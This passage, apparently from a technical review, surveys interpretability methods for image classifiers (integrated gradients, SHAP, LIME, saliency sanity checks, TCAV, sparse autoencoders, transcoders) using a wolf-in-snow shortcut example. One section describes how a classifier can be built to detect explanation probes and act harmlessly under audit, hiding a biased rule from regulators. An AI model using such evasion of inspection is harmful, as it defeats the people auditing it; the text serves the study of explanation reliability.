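IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

For the regression, with a baseline of zero for both cues, snow gets 0.39 and the animal gets 0.10. The scores add up to 0.493, the difference between the output for the photo (0.993) and for the baseline (0.5). This property is called completeness. The scores have the same 4 to 1 ratio as the contributions of the two cues, whereas the gradients have the 2 to 1 ratio of the weights.

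But with a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a score of zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, so the method could never count a wolf's black nose as evidence.

Integrated gradients and LIME look very different but can give similar answers. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) proved in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that LIME's weights approach a fixed limit as the number of copies grows. These limiting weights are similar to the sums of the integrated gradients within each superpixel.

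Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. For a photo, imagine starting with every patch greyed out and restoring the patches one at a time. A patch's Shapley value is the rise in the output when it appears, averaged over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

M is the number of patches, and the sum runs over every set S of patches that doesn't include patch i. With two snow patches, each raises the output by 0.8 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, so each gets the average, 0.4. The starting value is 0.1 instead of LIME's 0.3, so the total for the whole photo is the correct 0.9 rather than an impossible probability. But the sum is still wrong when only one snow patch is shown, because it is 0.5 and the classifier's output is 0.9.

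Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced a version for classifiers, called SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that among explanations that add up one score per part, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores sum to the output, absent parts get zero, and a part's score never falls when the classifier changes so that the part contributes at least as much in every combination. LIME's kernel is a rule of thumb and doesn't guarantee these properties. They also found a kernel that makes LIME's regression produce Shapley values. This kernel forces the fit to be exact for the whole photo and for the fully greyed-out one. With 50 patches, it gives a copy missing one patch the same weight as a copy with only one patch left, whereas LIME's kernel strongly favours the nearly complete copy.

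Proofs of this kind show which method follows from a list of requirements, but those requirements may not match what a tester needs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which both start at 0 and end at 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that ends at 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is the only method with certain properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then gave four sets of requirements that, within a class of methods, only integrated gradients meets.

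### Maps that survive a scrambled network

Attribution maps often look convincing because they outline the object in the photo. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map after each step. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. A faithful map should change considerably in both tests.

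Plain gradients passed the test, and so did Grad-CAM, which takes gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Guided backpropagation failed. It produces cleaner pictures by setting negative gradients to zero on the way back through each ReLU, but its maps barely changed as the weights became random. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in a photo without a neural network. Such a map would be especially misleading for a snow detector. A husky has many more edges than smooth snow, so the map would outline the dog, and the tester would think the classifier responded to the animal.

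For integrated gradients, the result depends on how the maps are compared. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird remained visible and the rankings of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when they kept the scores' signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost at once. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise reports a correlation near zero after only the last layer was randomised.

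Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute some of the failures to the choice of photos. If a photo contains a single centred object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to that object, so even a perfect method would give similar maps. Yona and Greenfeld joined pairs of ImageNet photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes, here the espresso. Guided backpropagation marked both objects for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

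*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found problems with the test. A method that produced random noise would pass with an excellent score, because two noise maps have nothing in common. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact, so parts of the image that the lower layers don't respond to should stay unmarked. When Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did substantially better than gradients and integrated gradients.

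Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it to check the maps of a new kind of network. Given these replies, the test can't rank methods or prove that a map is faithful. If a map stays the same, that is still a reason to repeat the test on photos with several objects, as Yona and Greenfeld did. The dispute matters less for LIME, which fits its weights directly to the network's outputs, so a large change in the outputs changes the weights too.

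### Classifiers built to fool LIME

LIME depends on the outputs for its altered copies, and few real photos have grey patches in them. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) shows how a dishonest owner could exploit this. The owner trains a detector to distinguish real inputs from the altered ones that explanation methods produce, and builds a combined classifier e:

- If the input looks real, e gives the output of the biased classifier.
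- If the input looks altered, e gives the output of a harmless one.

The owner could hide a snow detector by making the classifier respond to snow in ordinary photos and to the animal whenever it detected grey patches. LIME would then give most of the weight to the wolf's face. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence and describes the danger for decisions about parole, bail and credit, where a regulator may be able to query a classifier but not inspect it.

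The problem also affects honest builders, though less severely. Their classifiers usually haven't been trained on photos with grey patches, so the outputs for such photos may be unreliable. Replacing a patch may also fail to remove the feature it contains. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME as replacing a patch with an average of neighbouring pixels. In the middle of a snowfield, that average is nearly white, so the output of a classifier that responds to pale ground might hardly change.

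*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* proposes a variant of LIME that fills the removed parts of an image with generated content. The altered copies should look more realistic, but if the removed part was snow in a snowfield, the generator will probably replace it with more snow.

### Impossibility results

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether an attribution can reveal how the output responds to changes near the photo. Suppose three classifiers respond only to the amount of snow, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the photo has an amount of 1:

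| Classifier | Output with no snow | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Attribution to snow | Effect of removing a tenth of the snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off early | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | none |
| Rises steadily | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| Peaks halfway | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.02 |

With a snowless baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give snow a score of 0.80 in all three cases, because completeness requires it. You can't tell from this score whether a small change in the amount of snow would affect the output, or whether a little more snow would raise or lower it.

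The theorem generalises this to any method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a rule that uses the score to decide between two descriptions of how the classifier responds to a feature near the photo. The rule's specificity is its chance of keeping the first description when it is true, and its sensitivity is its chance of rejecting the first when the second is true, both for the least favourable classifier. For neural networks of moderate size,

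specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing. This is a worst case, and the networks that training produces might be easier. In a very simple family of functions, though, the sign of the score was wrong for between a quarter and a half of the cases on average.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could identify the features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but every method was near chance on images.

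The image result is weak evidence about LIME as Ribeiro and colleagues used it. Bilodeau and colleagues treated single pixels as the features, and their version of LIME added random noise to the image instead of greying out superpixels. A single pixel rarely matters in a photo, and a tester who suspects snow wants to know about a whole region. The theorem doesn't cover LIME either, because LIME's scores don't have to add up to the model's output.

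They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the classifier directly. They calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of classifiers sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark, without false alarms, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. One could query the wolf classifier this way, without attribution, by pasting snow into husky photos and counting how many predictions switch to "wolf".

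*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. The proof takes four lines, and the paper includes a computer-checked version. In the wolf photos, for example, snow and wolves always appear together, so one training run may produce a classifier that relies mostly on snow and another a classifier that relies mostly on the animal. A ranking that stays the same for both classifiers must be wrong about one of them. The ranking can avoid this only by changing between classifiers, which makes it unstable, or by leaving snow and animal unranked, which makes it incomplete. This matters little to someone testing a single finished classifier, because she needs a ranking only for that one.

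Some newer methods produce explanations that meet a statistical target instead of a single best explanation. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) describes one whose explanations are meant to reproduce the classifier's prediction at a chosen confidence level. At 95% confidence, explanations based on superpixels and Kernel SHAP, the regression form of Shapley values, met the target on all six image datasets tested. Superpixels met the target more consistently than individual pixels did, but with one gradient-based method they fell to 86% on a dataset of playing cards.

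### Patches without names

Given a photo of a husky in snow, LIME returns a set of patches, and the person looking at them supplies the word "snow". The patches are also pale, smooth and free of grass, so marking them can't show which of these properties the classifier responds to.

Some features are spread across the whole image, so highlighting patches can't show them. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photos "retro". Every patch is sepia, so no choice of patches can express the rule. A shortcut based on JPEG compression would be just as hard to show, because compression leaves traces throughout the image.

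Each explanation also covers only one photo. The same word can appear in many posts, so Ribeiro and colleagues could add up its importance across them and select a small, varied set of explanations for people to read. They had no such procedure for photos, because a superpixel in one photo has no obvious counterpart in another.

Ayyar and colleagues argue that methods like LIME can't help to improve a network because they don't identify the layers or filters that connect the wrong region to the output. That conclusion is too strong, because the online workers did improve a classifier by deleting words from its inputs, though snow is harder to delete from images.

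Methods that use a network's gradients have the same limitation, although they have access to its interior. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Rotating a layer's activations and adjusting the next layer's weights can produce such a pair, with snow represented by a single unit in one network and spread over several units in the other. Integrated gradients gives both networks the same map, and so does LIME if it uses the same altered copies of the image, so neither map can show which unit or direction carries the response to snow.

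## Giving human names to units and directions

Researchers can name part of a network by picking a unit and working out what it responds to, or by picking a concept such as snow and looking for the direction that represents it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls the first approach reverse engineering and the second concept-based interpretability. The first can produce a name that fits only part of what the unit responds to, and the second can find a direction for snow that the classifier never uses.

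### Matching units to labelled regions

Network Dissection, the method behind the rotation test on AlexNet, names units automatically. Bau and colleagues merged several image collections in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each thing appears. They then compared each unit with 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
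2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge the grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold. Call this region M.
4. Compare M with L, the region where people marked the concept.

The score is the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area, with both added up over the images:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

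A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit gets the name of the highest-scoring one, so a unit that responds to several unrelated things still gets only one name.

That threshold is lenient. Suppose people marked 100,000 pixels as snow, and the unit's region M covers 20,000 pixels, of which 5,000 are snow. The score is 5,000/115,000, or 0.043, so the unit can count as a snow detector although three quarters of its strongest responses are to something else. The threshold is too strict for very common concepts. M covers only about 0.5% of the total area, so even a perfect detector for a colour that fills more than an eighth of that area would fail. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing networks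 than for naming a particular unit.

Online raters also checked the names by looking at 15 images with highlighted patches and deciding whether a phrase described most of them. For AlexNet's fifth layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names written by people. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only units for which raters had already accepted a human description (194 of 256 in the fifth layer), so the share of good names among all units is probably lower.

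The list of concepts also limits which names a unit can get. A unit that responded to JPEG compression would get no name or a wrong one, because compression isn't on the list. According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, and a match doesn't show that removing the unit would affect how the network handles the concept.

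### Pictures made to activate a unit

Feature visualization doesn't need a list. The researcher starts with random noise, computes how each pixel affects the unit's activation, changes the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats:

x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

x is the image, a(x) is the unit's activation, and η is the step size. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that generating a picture this way can separate what causes the activation from what merely accompanies the cause. If a unit responds to snow, and every snowy photo in the collection also contains a wolf, the photos that activate the unit most will show both, but a generated picture needs to show only snow.

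Without constraints, the procedure produces noise and fine patterns that activate the unit strongly but look like no real photo. Researchers suppress these by penalising fine detail, by shifting and rotating the image between steps, or by allowing only images from a generator trained on real photos. Stronger constraints give more realistic pictures, but they also make it harder to tell what comes from the network and what comes from the constraint. For example, a generator trained on the wolf photos might well add a wolf to the picture even if the unit responds only to snow.

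A single generated picture can show only part of what a unit responds to. In one example, the picture had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah and his co-authors then generated several pictures at once and rewarded differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, but all of them had the texture of fur. Real photos broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. But rewarding differences can also add irrelevant details, so the pictures still need checking against photos. Sharkey and colleagues cite studies suggesting that ordinary photos may be more useful for interpretation than generated pictures. They also cite work in which researchers deliberately built networks with misleading visualizations.

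### Captions based on the strongest activations

Language models can now name units and directions. Sharkey and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which Hernandez and colleagues (2022) applied to image networks and Bills and colleagues (2023) applied to language models. A program collects the inputs that activate a unit most, and a model describes what they have in common. A person or another model then uses the description to predict the unit's activation on further inputs. More accurate predictions give the description a higher score.

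The main danger is that a unit's strongest activations may be unrepresentative. Suppose a unit has an activation of about 9 on each of 200 photos of snow, and about 3 on each of 5,000 photos of white vans, bathtubs and wedding dresses. Anyone who looked at the top 200 photos would call it a snow unit. But the next layer multiplies the unit's activation by the same weight for every photo, and snow accounts for only 1,800 of the 16,800 total activation, or 11%, so ablating the unit would mostly affect photos without snow.

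The meaning people assign to a unit or direction also depends on the collection of examples they see. Sharkey and colleagues report that people gave the same directions in the language model BERT very different meanings when the examples came from different texts. A better test of a caption uses inputs from the unit's whole range of activation, including some that should leave the unit inactive if the caption is right. In the example, photos of white vans would show that "snow" is too narrow, but only if the test included them.

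### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked people to judge whether the things units respond to are shortcuts. They used a ResNet-50 that had trained on photos with small alterations designed to fool it. Earlier work had found that this kind of training, called adversarial training, gives units that people can interpret more easily. The layer just before the class scores has 2,048 units, and Singla and Feizi ranked them for each class by

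importance = (average activation on photos that the network assigns to the class) × (weight from the unit to the class)

This is the same product of value and weight that measured the snow's contribution in the two-input wolf regression. They kept the five most important units for each of 232 classes, giving 1,160 class-unit pairs.

Five crowd workers judged each pair of a unit and a class. They saw the five photos that activated the unit most among those the network assigned to the class, with heatmaps of the relevant region. They also saw versions of the photos altered to activate the unit more. The altered versions can settle cases that a heatmap leaves open. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered photo amplified the wires. After reading a definition of the class, the workers decided whether the highlighted thing was part of the main object, a separate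 object or the background. If most of them chose a separate object or the background, the pair counted as a shortcut.

The workers marked 160 of the 1,160 pairs as shortcuts, spread over 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were shortcuts. Shortcuts were more common among the fourth and fifth units than among the top ones, so examining more than five units per class would probably reveal more shortcuts.

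Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the search to all 1,000 classes. They found 630 shortcuts in 357 classes, about twice as many shortcuts as Neuhaus and colleagues later confirmed with stricter criteria. Singla's team also checked whether each unit's heatmaps kept highlighting the same thing across the 20% of the class's training photos that activated it most. Workers confirmed this for 96.5% of the class-unit pairs that weren't shortcuts, but for only 86.8% of the shortcuts. So for roughly one shortcut in eight, a name based on the five photos that activated the unit most is doubtful even within the top 20%, and nobody checked the other 80%.

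### How much accuracy depends on the shortcuts

To test whether ordinary networks rely on the same shortcuts, Singla and Feizi added random noise to the highlighted regions, keeping it weak enough to leave the content recognisable. A normally trained ResNet-50 labelled 95.4% of the photos of drakes (male ducks) correctly. Noise on any shortcut region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points (27 of the 65 photos per unit), while noise on any region of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points (3 photos).

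The drake is an extreme case. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some shortcut lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some part of the object. That criterion is loose because it can compare the most damaging shortcut with the least important part of the object. Across classes, noise on shortcuts and noise on objects lowered the accuracy of four standard networks by similar amounts.

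Noise can also cause errors for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, since training photos rarely contain noisy patches. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) therefore used unedited photos in *Spuriosity Rankings*. They sorted the photos of each class by how strongly its shortcut units responded, so otters in water came first and otters on land last. They then compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation photos in each of the 357 classes. All 89 networks they tested were between 10 and 30 points less accurate when the shortcut was missing.

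Some of that gap may exist because an otter on land is harder to recognise for other reasons, such as an unusual pose. But Wang and colleagues closed most of it by adjusting only the last layer of five networks, using the 100 training photos per class with the weakest shortcuts. The gap fell below 5 points, while overall accuracy dropped by 1 to 3 points. Using the same number of randomly chosen photos didn't close the gap. As with Waterbirds, the earlier layers evidently represented the objects well enough already.

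The gaps were also similar from network to network, with an average correlation of 0.69 across classes. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training data matters much more than the training method. This also supports their use of one adversarially trained network to find shortcuts in others. In 15.7% of the classes, however, the gap was reversed. Networks were 54.2 points less accurate on "car wheel" photos that prominently showed a car, presumably because they classified the photos as one of ImageNet's car classes. Many such photos contain objects from two classes, so the errors may be due as much to the labels as to the networks.

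The two tests gave different results for CLIP, a network trained on captioned web images. In the noise test, Singla and colleagues found it highly susceptible to shortcuts. On unedited photos, Wang and colleagues found that it was more accurate without the shortcuts than its accuracy with them would predict. A network's apparent reliance on shortcuts therefore depends partly on how they are removed. To reduce this reliance, Singla and colleagues tried adding noise outside the object during training. This raised accuracy by 12 points on photos with noise outside the object and did not lower it on clean ones. But because training had included that kind of noise, some of the gain may simply reflect familiarity.

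### From photos of snow to a direction

A linear probe starts from the name. It is a linear classifier that takes a layer's activations as its inputs and predicts whether a concept is present. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, built a test on top of this, called TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". To find out whether a network's score for "wolf" depends on snow, a tester would:

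1. Collect photos of snow and a set of random photos. In some experiments, Kim and colleagues used only 30 photos from an image search.
2. Record the activations of one layer for all of them.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector v at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the snow photos, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each wolf photo, calculate whether a tiny step along v would raise the wolf score.
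5. Report the share of wolf photos for which it would.

In symbols, f(x) stands for the layer's activations and h for the wolf score that the remaining layers compute from them:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

TCAV score = (number of wolf photos with S(x) > 0) / (number of wolf photos)

Suppose the layer has two units. The snow photos average (5, 4) and the random photos average (1, 1). If both groups are equally spread out in all directions, the best boundary is at right angles to the line between the averages. That line runs along (4, 3), which gives v = (0.8, 0.6) after scaling to length 1. Let the wolf score be

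h = 2 · max(0, a₁ − 1) − a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the two activations. If a₁ is above 1, raising a₁ by a small amount raises the score by twice as much, and raising a₂ lowers it by the same amount, so S = 2 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1. If a₁ is below 1, only a₂ matters, and S = −0.6.

| Wolf photo | Activations | Wolf score | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 4) | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | (4, 2) | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | (3, 3) | 1 | 1 |
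| 4 | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | (0.5, 1) | −1 | −0.6 |

S is positive for four of the five photos, so the TCAV score is 0.8.

Any two sets of photos produce some vector, even if neither set has a theme. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photos each time. They accept a concept only if the average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5. In two widely used image networks, the accepted concepts included red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Huskies often pull dogsleds but aren't part of them, so the last one is a shortcut. Kim and colleagues also built a dataset for which the right answer was approximately known. They report that TCAV closely tracked that answer, while people could not recover it from saliency maps.

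The score depends only on how often S is positive, not on how large it is. In the regression with a weight of 1 on the animal and 2 on the snow, a step along either cue raises the output for every photo, so both get a TCAV score of 1, although snow contributes four times as much. Snow would still get a score of 1 if its weight were 0.001. Kim and colleagues mention the option of using the size of S instead, which would help a tester distinguish a snow detector from a wolf classifier whose output rises only slightly with snow.

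### Decoding snow from a classifier that ignores it

A successful probe is evidence that snow can be decoded from the activations, but the classifier may not use it. Suppose one unit holds 1 for a wolf and another holds 1 for snow, and the last layer gives the wolf unit a weight of 3 and the snow unit a weight of 0. A probe will find the snow every time, even though it has no effect on the output. Snow is also easy to decode from raw pixels, so a probe will probably find it in any layer that keeps most of the information about the photo.

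TCAV partly solves this problem, because S is zero here. But a probe is also a trained classifier, so it can learn a shortcut too. Suppose half of the snow photos from an image search show sled dogs, and none of the random photos do. One unit responds to dog-like shapes and another to snow, so their average activations are (0.5, 1) for the snow photos and (0, 0) for the random ones. The direction from the random average to the snow average is v = (0.45, 0.89), which is also the direction of a probe's weights after its first training step. Suppose also that the network's wolf score rises with dog-like shapes and does not depend on snow. A step along v then raises the wolf score for every wolf photo, so snow gets a TCAV score of 1.

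Repeating the procedure 500 times doesn't catch this mistake, because only the random photos change and the sled dogs are there every time. Once the tester notices the dogs, one remedy is to compare two chosen concepts, which produces what Kim and colleagues call a relative concept vector. With photos of dogs in snow and dogs on grass, the averages are (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the dog cancels out and the TCAV score drops to zero.

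*Explaining Explainability* (2024) examines this entanglement of concepts and two other weaknesses. A concept's vectors can be inconsistent between layers, so TCAV can support opposite conclusions depending on the layer. The vectors can also depend on where the concept appears in the image, because Kim and colleagues flatten image layers into one long list with a separate entry for each position. A probe therefore gives each position its own weights, as the 2016 wolf regression did for each part of the frame, and one trained on photos with snow along the bottom may miss snow on a roof.

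Sharkey and colleagues recommend testing probes on data that differs from their training data in relevant ways. A snow probe, for example, could be tested on images of roofs, night scenes and snow without animals. Another easy control is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. If the probe does equally well there, its accuracy is weak evidence about what the original network has learned.

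### Removing or swapping the direction

None of these controls can establish that the classifier uses the direction. For that, Sharkey and colleagues recommend intervening on the activations. The simplest intervention removes whatever lies along v from the list of activations a:

a′ = a − (a · v) v

For the first wolf photo in the table, a · v is 6.4, and removing the component along v changes the activations from (5, 4) to (−0.12, 0.16). The wolf score falls from 4 to −0.16, so this photo's label depends on the direction. But if the layer ends with a ReLU, it never produces a negative activation, and the later layers may respond to −0.12 in unpredictable ways. Setting the component to 1.4, its average over the random photos, avoids the negative activation and gives activations of (1, 1) and a score of −1.

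Some of the fall in the wolf score may come from other features that overlap with v, as ears overlapped with snow in the two-unit example. Removing a few other directions of similar importance would show whether the score is unusually sensitive to v.

A tester can also swap activations between photos. She takes a photo of a wolf in snow and a copy with the snow replaced by grass, copies the component along v from one photo's activations into the other's, and checks whether the output changes as it does when the photo itself is changed. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues developed, uses such pairs to learn the directions. The method needs much more specialised data than a probe does. Sharkey and colleagues report that Makelov and colleagues (2023) found cases where swapping activations along learned directions can give a misleading picture of the network's mechanism,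 though other researchers contest this.

### Malamutes on grass

Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, combined the two approaches on the Alaskan malamute and the Siberian husky, which even people find hard to tell apart. They studied an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each breed, they first split the activations that supported its label into six components and displayed each one as crops from photos. Both sets of crops showed noses, eyes, ears and fur, and looked nearly the same.

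Herdt and Otero Baguer tested the malamute crops by joining the best crop for each of the six components into one image and giving it to the network. The network assigned a probability of only 0.14 to "malamute" and 0.37 to "Eskimo dog", so the crops explained a generic sled dog at best.

They then trained a linear classifier to separate activations that supported "malamute" from those that supported "husky", and kept the activations on the malamute side. The six new components included dog feet on grass, plain grass and the tops of human heads. An image made from these crops got a probability of 0.50 for "malamute".

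To test the human heads, they cut a person out of a photo the network had labelled "malamute" and pasted the person into the lower right corner of 60 photos it had labelled "husky". As a control, they pasted a black shape in the same place.

| Version of the photos | Average probability of "husky" | Average probability of "malamute" |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| With the person | 0.265 | 0.265 |
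| With the black shape | 0.342 | 0.189 |

The black shape lowered both probabilities slightly, so covering part of the photo doesn't explain the rise for "malamute". Adding the person made the average probabilities for the two breeds equal, which is a substantial effect for something irrelevant to a dog's breed. But the cut-out came from a malamute photo and may have included other cues, such as the lighting or a bit of background. A person from a husky photo and an object such as a chair would have been useful controls. Herdt and Otero Baguer did not run a similar test for grass, so the only evidence for that shortcut is the crops and the names they gave them. Singla and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes ResNets more sensitive to shortcuts, so an ordinary ResNet-50 might respond less to the person.

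## Splitting activations into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder does not require people to choose concepts in advance, whereas Network Dissection needs a list of concepts and TCAV needs photos of the concept the tester has in mind. It is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a long list that it also learns. People examine the directions afterwards, so they could find a snow feature without having thought to look for one. Researchers designed the method to undo superposition, and Dhimoila and colleagues call it the default approach for extracting concepts from a network.

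### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns the list of activations x into a much longer list of feature activations f. The decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

Each row of E is the direction along which the encoder reads a feature, and each column of D is the direction that the feature adds to the sum. The constants b and c are learned too. Training lowers

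loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to each feature's activation, and λ sets its weight. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, describe a loophole in this loss. Halving every feature activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. Designers therefore fix the length of each decoder direction at 1 or include the length in the penalty.

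Suppose the encoder and decoder have both learned the directions, 120 degrees apart, along which the two-unit layer stored snow, ears and a collar. For a photo with only snow, the decoder returns exactly the original activations, (1, 0). For a photo with snow and ears, the encoder outputs only 0.5 for each, so the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), half the original activations.

The penalty causes an error even for the photo with only snow. With λ = 0.1, the loss is (1 − f)² + 0.1f, which is lowest at f = 0.95 instead of 1, so training makes the snow feature slightly too weak, an effect called shrinkage. A top-k autoencoder avoids shrinkage by dropping the penalty, keeping the k largest feature activations and setting the rest to zero. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) also describes a gated version, which computes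 separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is.

Training doesn't name the features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues named a language model's features by reading the passages that activated each one most and checking which words became more or less likely when they ablated it. For image models, researchers look at the photos that activate a feature most. These names can mislead in the same way as names for single units.

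Sparse features seem to fit human categories better than units do. Olson and colleagues trained autoencoders on all 40 layers of DINOv2 and looked for features that were active on every class in a category and on no others, such as all the whales or all the woodwind instruments. Of 491,520 features, 479 matched a category almost perfectly, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the network's 61,440 units. That is only about one feature in a thousand, and the measure doesn't test whether the network's output depends on these features.

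### Transcoders imitate a layer's computation

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations in a layer, but not how the layer computes them. A transcoder learns the computation. It takes a layer's input and predicts the layer's output, again through a long list of features, few of which are active at once. In a transformer it stands in for the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. (Another part, attention, moves information between positions.)

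A cross-layer transcoder imitates the MLPs of all layers together. Its features in one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and of every later one:

zˡ = φ(Eˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = D¹ˡ z¹ + D²ˡ z² + … + Dˡˡ zˡ

Here xˡ is the input of the MLP in layer l, ŷˡ is the predicted output, zˡ holds the feature activations, and φ sets small values to zero. Each matrix D converts one layer's features into a contribution to another layer. Training lowers the sum of the squared error over all layers and a sparsity penalty.

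The matrices are fixed after training, so a researcher can calculate how strongly one feature drives a later one without running any photos through the network. Suppose each unit of feature s adds (0.6, 0.2) to the activations that feature t reads, and t's row in the encoder is (2, −1). Each unit of s then raises t's reading by 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1. With sparse autoencoders, the network's own non-linear computation lies between the features of two layers, so researchers have to estimate such effects for each input separately.

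The calculation is only as accurate as the transcoder's imitation of the original network. Chen, Li and Peng (2026) adapted cross-layer transcoders to image networks in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, and they acknowledge that the method reflects attention only indirectly.

### A profession classifier that relied on gender

Marks and colleagues used sparse features to repair a text classifier, the closest language counterpart to the snow detector. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, to sort professional biographies into professors and nurses. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could rely on gender as the wolf classifier had relied on snow. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It got 61.9% of the professions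 right, while its outputs matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

Their repair method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much ablating each sparse feature would affect the classifier's performance on the biased training set, and keep the features with large effects.
2. Inspect each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant ones by setting them to zero.
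4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

The first step left 67 features. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. The table gives the results on the balanced set, where a gender figure of 50% means the output no longer follows gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
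|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After ablating 55 single units | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The comparison gives single units an advantage, because Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to choose them. They had also tried to judge units by eye, but gave up because almost none were interpretable. Further training on biased data helps after the ablation, presumably because the activations then carry little information about gender and the classifier has to use information about the profession.

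The ablation did more damage in a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. Removing 43 of 46 features raised accuracy on professions from 67.7% to only 76.0%, but further training brought it to 95.0%. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect, so the gain came from the choice of features.

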